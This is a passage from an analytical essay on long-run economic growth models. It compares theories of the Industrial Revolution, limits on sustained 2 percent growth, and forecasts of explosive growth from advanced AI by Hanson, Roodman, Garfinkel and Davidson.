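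Hansen and colleagues applied the model to England from 1245 to 1845, using Clark's estimates. They set factory productivity at 25 in 1745, the smallest whole number that makes factories worth building that year, so the date of the change is an input. The model then shows how the change could have unfolded, with factories immediately using 31 percent of capital and 12 percent of labour, and over 95 percent of labour by 1895. They conclude that the transition could not realistically have come much earlier, because farm productivity peaked in the fifteenth century and made factories uncompetitive. But there are no measurements of factory productivity from before factories existed, and Clark's high estimates of medieval productivity are themselves doubtful.

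In a more informative experiment, they let farm productivity keep growing after 1445 instead of falling, and factories still became profitable in 1745. Population had grown in response and brought wages back down, which returned the threshold to its old level. In this model, better farming delays industry only temporarily.

A lasting rise in income while production still depended on land would count against the model. Britain's gains in output per person during the seventeenth century look like such a case if the switch came in 1745, though the early spread of coal suggests that the move away from land had already begun. The model correctly implies that land becomes less important. According to Hansen and Prescott, the value of American farmland fell from 88 percent of a year's output in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

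### When education starts to pay

Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) tries to explain both the acceleration and the fall in births. It is the founding paper of unified growth theory, and its core is a loop between three decisions and outcomes:

technology growth = g(e, L)

education per child = e(technology growth)

number of children × (τ + e) = γ

e is the education each child receives and L is population. In the first line, g is a function that rises with both. In the third, τ is the share of a parent's time needed to raise a child without schooling, e is the extra share that education takes, and γ is the total share of time the parent spends on children.

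In a small population, technology improves so slowly that education isn't worthwhile, and e is zero. As in any Malthusian economy, each improvement increases the population instead of permanently raising incomes. But the larger population also produces more ideas, so technology improves slightly faster in the next generation. After many generations, the pace passes a threshold where techniques change so often that educated people, who adapt more easily, have an advantage. Parents then begin to educate their children. Better-educated people innovate faster, which makes schooling still more valuable.

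For a time, rising incomes let parents have more children and educate them too. Once families are comfortably above subsistence, the third equation implies a trade-off between the number of children and their education. If γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.15, a parent who doesn't educate their children has two. Each child has only one parent in the model, so population doubles every generation. If education takes another 0.15 per child, the parent has one child and population stays level. Income per person can then grow almost as fast as technology allows.

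Of the four models, this one most clearly explains how a gradual cause can change the regime. At first the economy has a stable resting point with slow progress and no schooling, and it returns to that point after a plague or a good invention. No outside event is needed to end this pattern, because population growth slowly moves the resting point until it disappears. The economy then heads for another one with rapid progress and widespread education.

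In the theory, faster technical change makes education more valuable, and births fall as a result. France fits this sequence poorly, because French families were already having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, before there was much industry or mass schooling. This doesn't refute the theory for the world as a whole, but it suggests that fertility can fall for other reasons. Nielsen's claim that regional output never took off would be a more basic objection, if his charts were precise enough to support it.

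This explanation should also be distinguishable from Kremer's. In his model births fall because people get rich, whereas in Galor and Weil's births depend on the pace of technical change. Countries that grew rich without much change in the skills their workers needed would be a useful comparison.

### Was it inevitable?

Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) combines the feedback between people and ideas with a changing reward for invention. Roodman credits Jones with going furthest in fitting such a model to history, using population and income since 25,000 BCE. In Jones's version, percentage growth in ideas also gets harder to sustain as ideas accumulate. When the stock of ideas quadruples, the same number of people produce only twice as many new ones, so the stock's percentage growth rate halves unless population rises.

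The feedback pushes the economy towards a takeoff, but in the simulations the most important factor in the move to modern growth is a rise in the share of output that goes to inventors. Jones links this rise to better institutions, such as property rights. On this view, some industrial revolution may have been likely sooner or later, but its date depended on institutions. The model doesn't explain why institutions improved, so their improvement is a change of regime, unlike Kremer's acceleration. Evidence that invention sped up well before inventors earned more from it would count against this explanation.

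Jones's model also suggests how an abrupt change in institutions could produce a smooth curve of output. If a new patent law doubled technology growth overnight, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, technology after fifty years would be only 5 percent better than it would have been without the law. Even if population had fully caught up, total output would be about 16 percent higher, with 1 − α at one third. That difference is well within the margin of error for world output in 1700, so nobody could find the law's effect in the data or date it.

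Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, argues against an abrupt change, using a model in which population growth raises the number of people the environment can support. Up to a certain population size, each extra person makes the whole society more productive. Beyond that size, the benefit fades and the burden of consumption grows. Starting from conditions set long before industry, the model can reproduce both the modern population explosion and the recent slowdown, so Stutz concludes that the explosion had pre-industrial causes. A good fit shows that a sudden break isn't needed to explain the pattern, but it can't rule one out, especially when the starting conditions are so uncertain.

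Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, go further and call the takeoff's occurrence in England "largely accidental". In their model, people tinker with existing goods, or combine up to four of them, and occasionally get a useful new one. For M kinds of goods,

new goods per period = q × (M/36 + pairs/144 + trios/324 + groups of four/576)

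where q, about 0.0006, sets the overall success rate. The larger the combination, the less likely it is to work. But the number of possible combinations grows very fast. Fifty goods make 1,225 pairs and about 230,000 groups of four. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million groups of four, which is 17 times as many. New goods therefore appear rarely for a very long time and then in a flood, although the rule never changes.

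Koppl and colleagues calculate world output by multiplying the number of goods by a mix of capital and labour, and they choose parameter values to match output since the year 1. They take population from historical estimates, so their model doesn't explain why population growth stopped absorbing the gains in output. They also criticise Jones's model for having many parameters, though theirs needs nine.

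Takeoff is certain in the model because the number of goods never falls. Real societies can lose technologies, as the Tasmanians did, and several early losses could delay or prevent takeoff. If records showed that new kinds of goods had long appeared at a constant rate, even as the number of existing goods grew, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

The claim about England doesn't follow from the simulation, which treats the world as one economy. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seize people's goods discourage invention, and retell a Roman story in which Caesar kills the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the value of gold. They treat this as a lower q and argue that takeoff would still come eventually. But in their equation, halving q roughly doubles the wait. If a takeoff that began building in the year 1 would otherwise arrive in 1800, institutions bad enough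 to halve q could postpone it until about 3600. Institutions that can delay the Industrial Revolution by eighteen centuries are hardly incidental to it, even if some takeoff was bound to happen.

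## What this implies for claims that one era is unique

People who call an era uniquely transformative may mean that it brought the largest absolute gain, brought the largest proportional gain per century, or changed the process of growth. Evidence for one of these claims often does little to support the others.

### Records in an economy that never changes

Suppose output doubles every century, which takes steady growth of about 0.7 percent a year.

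| Century | Output at the start | Output at the end | Absolute gain | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100% |
| Tenth | 512 | 1,024 | 512 | 100% |

If an economy starts at 1 and doubles every century, it grows by 512 in the tenth century and by 511 in the previous nine combined. People in any century could correctly say that theirs had produced more growth than all of earlier history, even though the growth rate never changed. With slower exponential growth, each century's absolute gain would still be the largest so far, but before long it would no longer exceed all the earlier gains combined.

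On a hyperbola, every century sets a record for proportional as well as absolute gain, even though the rule governing growth stays the same. That rule can also change without growth setting a record. For example, the fall in births changed how population responds to output and eventually slowed population growth.

In Roodman's series, the records fall later than the phrase "Industrial Revolution" suggests.

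| Period | Average gain per century | Output multiplies per century by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | $4 billion | 1.04 |
| 1000 to 1700 | $40 billion | 1.2 |
| 1700 to 1820 | $290 billion | 1.7 |
| 1820 to 1913 | $2.1 trillion | 4 |
| 1913 to 2019 | $67 trillion | 23 |

The century after 1913 ranks far ahead on both measures. Anyone who claims the Industrial Revolution was the unique era must either stretch the term to cover everything since, or argue that what happened in Britain around 1800 caused the later growth. The second option is reasonable, but a growth curve can't establish causation.

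Muehlhauser's summary of history, that "everything was awful for a very long time" until the Industrial Revolution, is mainly about absolute levels, which are often the right measure of welfare. If life expectancy rises from 30 to 60, people live thirty years longer on average, whatever the percentage increase. Freitas-Groff replies that earlier progress may have been proportionally as fast. That doesn't contradict Muehlhauser's summary, because most lives before 1800 could still have been short and poor.

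But the summary also makes earlier history sound unimportant, which doesn't follow from a record absolute gain. Without the first nine centuries of growth in the example, the tenth would have added 1 instead of 512.

### Can people notice a transition while it happens?

In The Technium, Kelly thinks a technological transition changes the process of growth, or "the rules of the game", and that people inside it can't perceive the change. He imagines a caveman by the fire who announces that the group is talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary even if such a change is under way.

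He is right that only later data can show whether a change lasts. But people such as Patrick Colquhoun noticed the transformation of British manufacturing as it happened, so "imperceptible" is too strong.

How much people notice a transition also depends on its speed. Hanson's mode with a doubling time of 58 years needs nearly four centuries to go from 10 to 90 percent of output, so no one lives to see much of the change. Everybody would notice a mode with a doubling time of one year, because it would need only about six years to make the same change.

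### How long can 2 percent growth last?

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a better argument that the present is unusual. He assumes that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way has fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time without going far faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

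The calculation adapts an earlier one by Hanson, quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*. Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every fifteen years, so in ten thousand years it would grow by a factor of 10^200.

In general, if M is the largest factor by which the economy can ever grow, then growth at rate r can continue for at most

ln(M) / r

years. With M at 10^70, growth of 2 percent a year can last about 8,100 years. Growth of 0.04 percent, the average in the first millennium, could last about 400,000. The answer depends only weakly on M, because M enters through its logarithm. If the true limit were a million times higher, 2 percent growth would gain only about 700 years.

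This formula doesn't depend on where a chart ends or how tall it is. A physical limit gives an exponential curve the special point that it otherwise lacks. Benjamin Franklin, Kelly's example of someone who would have seen a singularity in 1800, would have got a very different answer from ours. At the growth rate of the eighteenth century, the economy could have kept growing for more than 30,000 years.

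Fast growth is also recent. Before the late nineteenth century, world output never grew by 2 percent a year over a long period. So whether the Industrial Revolution was a break or a bend, growth at today's rate can make up only a small part of a human history that might last hundreds of thousands of years.

However, the argument singles out an era of up to about 80 centuries, not this century alone. Karnofsky concludes only that ours will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, and he notes that there could be more such centuries if output fell sharply in others. His argument would make ours the fastest of all only if growth exploded. If output doubled every year, it would reach the limit within about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, within about 20.

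His essay also compares two charts of the same data. The one starting in 1950 looks steady, and the one starting in 5000 BCE looks explosive. That comparison does depend on the period each chart covers, and the argument is stronger without it.

#### Does value need atoms?

The obvious objection is that output measures value, not matter. Email, for example, replaced billions of letters and used less paper. A commenter on the forum version of *This Can't Go On* found the connection between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure".

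Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that value could in principle keep growing. A single experience that sold for 10^85 of today's dollars, about 10^71 times what the world produces in a year, would be enough to make the economy that large. But a buyer who is indifferent to risk and values their own life at no more than a year of world output would then accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience.

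He also imagines an economy that produces, every second and for every atom in the galaxy, as much value as the world now produces in a year. By his figures, 2 percent growth would reach that level in 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 116 years earlier.

These examples make 10,000 years of real 2 percent growth hard to believe, but they rest on intuitions about how good an experience could be, and physics sets no clear limit on that. Atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways than there are atoms, so many improvements may be possible without extra matter. But having more possible arrangements doesn't make the best one proportionally more valuable, just as a computer with ten times the memory isn't astronomically more useful even though it can be in astronomically more states.

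Karnofsky says he never meant to prove such growth impossible. He asks why anyone should expect a trend a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries. That is a fair question, but it concerns real gains. Measured GDP could keep rising by 2 percent a year after real growth had stopped if statisticians' price indexes overstated quality improvements.

A version of this argument based on energy use has a firmer physical limit. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) starts from world energy use of 12 terawatts and lets it grow by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, energy use would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of the galaxy's hundred billion stars about 1,100 years later. This limit is hard to dispute, but GDP can grow faster than energy use, so it doesn't directly limit GDP.

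Another weakness is that a limit thousands of years away barely constrains growth over the next hundred. Growth might stay near 2 percent for centuries, fade soon or speed up first. Center on Long-Term Risk uses the same kind of calculation to argue for near-zero growth in the long run, but the arithmetic is also compatible with Karnofsky's view that an explosion in growth followed by a halt is more likely than a gradual slowdown.

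### What each forecast needs from the past

Several authors in this debate use economic history to forecast growth, partly to learn how advanced AI might affect it. Their forecasts depend on different assumptions about the Industrial Revolution.

#### Hanson's next growth mode

Hanson's forecast depends on the Industrial Revolution being one of a series of switches to new growth modes. He assumes the next speed-up will resemble the previous ones. In his preferred CES model, each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years shrinks by one of those same factors, the next mode's doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

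Those figures are less precise than they look because they come from only three speed-ups, one of which is the change from growth in animal brains to growth in human hunting populations. His simpler sum of exponentials gives a range of about three weeks to four years. The world economy has also never doubled in 6.3 years. With a starting doubling time of 20 years, roughly the pace of the 2010s, the CES model's two economic speed-ups would give four to seven weeks.

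The timing is much less certain. Assuming each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, Hanson gets ten possible dates for the next transition, depending on which model and which earlier mode he uses. Three of them, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he wrote. The others run from 2032 to 2162.

If the transition came, it would be obvious. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

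If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off transition, there is no series of growth modes to extend. If it was part of a hyperbola, the ratios between modes reflect where Hanson divided a continuous curve. Even if he is right about the past, the pattern may not continue. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Karnofsky accepts that there are no very strong reasons to expect a regular series, but treats Hanson's forecast as a reasonable best guess. He thinks his own case for a possible explosion in growth would survive in a somewhat weaker form if separate modes replaced smooth acceleration.

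#### Roodman's infinities

In Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in about 2047. Roodman doesn't believe this will happen. He takes the result as a sign that the human system is unstable, so growth is unlikely to stay steady and could speed up or collapse.

His conclusion requires that the Industrial Revolution was part of a long acceleration in which a larger economy grows faster, and that this feedback remains possible. It doesn't require the date to be right or the curve to be smooth, so his test showing surprisingly fast growth in the nineteenth century weakens it only somewhat. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a one-off transition to a self-correcting economy, his conclusion would be much weaker, because steady growth would then be the normal state.

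#### Garfinkel's doubts

Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than others had supposed. His argument requires only that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does. He also has doubts about Kremer's theory. It may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when more recent data are used for one of its main parameters, and it probably overstates how much new ideas contributed to growth before industrialization.

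This removes an argument for a growth explosion, but it isn't evidence against one. A transition that happened once could be followed by another, and the history of farming and industry gives no rule for predicting when. AI Impacts adds that if the Industrial Revolution was a highly improbable departure from the trend, specific new technologies probably caused it, which would suggest that technologies can sometimes change growth for the whole world.

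#### Davidson's three arguments

In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year by 2100. He calls this explosive growth and gives three arguments for taking it seriously.

His historical argument starts from the feedback between people and ideas that drives Kremer's model. Around 1880, richer families in the leading economies began to have fewer children, which broke the feedback. If AI systems could replace workers, higher output could again buy more labour, this time as machines, and growth could accelerate again.

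This argument holds only if the Industrial Revolution was at least partly a product of that feedback. It also implies that the decisive change in the growth process came in about 1880 and slowed growth compared with the path the economy had been on. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth favour a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks both explanations are partly right.

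His argument from modern growth models needs no view of the Industrial Revolution at all. If machines can do all the work, output is A × K, where K is capital and A is the output each unit of capital produces. If people reinvest a share s of output, a fraction δ of capital wears out each year and A grows at rate g, then

growth of output = s × A − δ + g

Suppose capital is worth three years' output, so A is one third, and people reinvest a quarter of output. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year and technology improves by 2 percent, output grows by 5.3 percent a year at first. Growth rises with A but takes about seventy years to reach 30 percent. It could reach that rate sooner if machines also speed up research. Full automation can therefore produce explosive growth in these models, but not necessarily at once.

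The third argument, from ignorance, is that growth has risen a great deal before and nobody is sure why, so nobody should rule out another rise. The argument works with any reading of the Industrial Revolution that accepts that growth rose. Davidson notes that world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. People who ruled out faster growth than they had seen would eventually have been wrong each time. But they would have been right for most of the past seven thousand years, so the argument is a reason to keep an open mind about another rise, not a reason to consider one highly probable.

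Davidson also tested how much Roodman's forecast depends on the starting date of the data by refitting the model from seven dates between 10,000 BCE and 1800. Every version predicted explosive growth eventually, but only those starting in 1300 or earlier gave it a better than even chance of happening by 2100. The model also predicted 7 percent growth for 2020, about twice the recent rate. When Davidson tied the forecast more closely to actual growth, the median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2082, and the upper end of the 80 percent range moved from 2065 to 2870.

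In the main text he puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then causes explosive growth. Elsewhere in the report he gives an overall figure of about 30 percent. Economists in the survey he cites were far more doubtful. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. However, they had seen growth rates only for the twentieth century and were not asked about advanced AI.

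### The growth chart in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers still use long-run charts, but different ones. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows American income per person since 1870 against a line growing at 2 percent a year. Income stays close to the line except during the Depression and the Second World War. In *Can AI break a 150-year trend without overheating the economy?*, the columnist Mike Dolan uses a similar chart from the asset manager BlackRock to suggest that the trend will probably still constrain the economy in the near term.

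A constant growth rate appears as a straight line on a semi-log chart, and such a line for the United States is good evidence that American growth has been steady through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. But the data begin after the Industrial Revolution, so they can't show how growth changes from one regime to another. They also leave out population growth and the rest of the world.

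*Eureka all day long* (2025), an article about AI and explosive growth, gives average annual growth in total world output of 0.1 percent from the year 1 to 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent in the twentieth. On these figures, acceleration looks normal. The article says that the world economy "just stagnated" before 1700, but at 0.1 percent a year, output grows more than fivefold in seventeen centuries. The single average for the twentieth century also hides the slowdown after the 1960s.

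Economists can use the American chart without predicting that growth will stay steady. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones notes that growth has been roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, but he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed it up. He expects "weak links", tasks that stay slow while others speed up, to delay the effect. Each person's desktop computer, for example, has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has risen by far less.

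History also cannot narrow the range of forecasts much. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. Forecasters disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do and how quickly businesses will use it.

A chart of total output would also show a new acceleration late. If American growth rose from 2 to 3 percent a year, income after a decade would be only about 10 percent above the old trend, a smaller gap than some past swings. Paul Christiano, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a hundredth of output, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. Once it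 makes up a tenth, it adds about five points, and a year or two later about ten.
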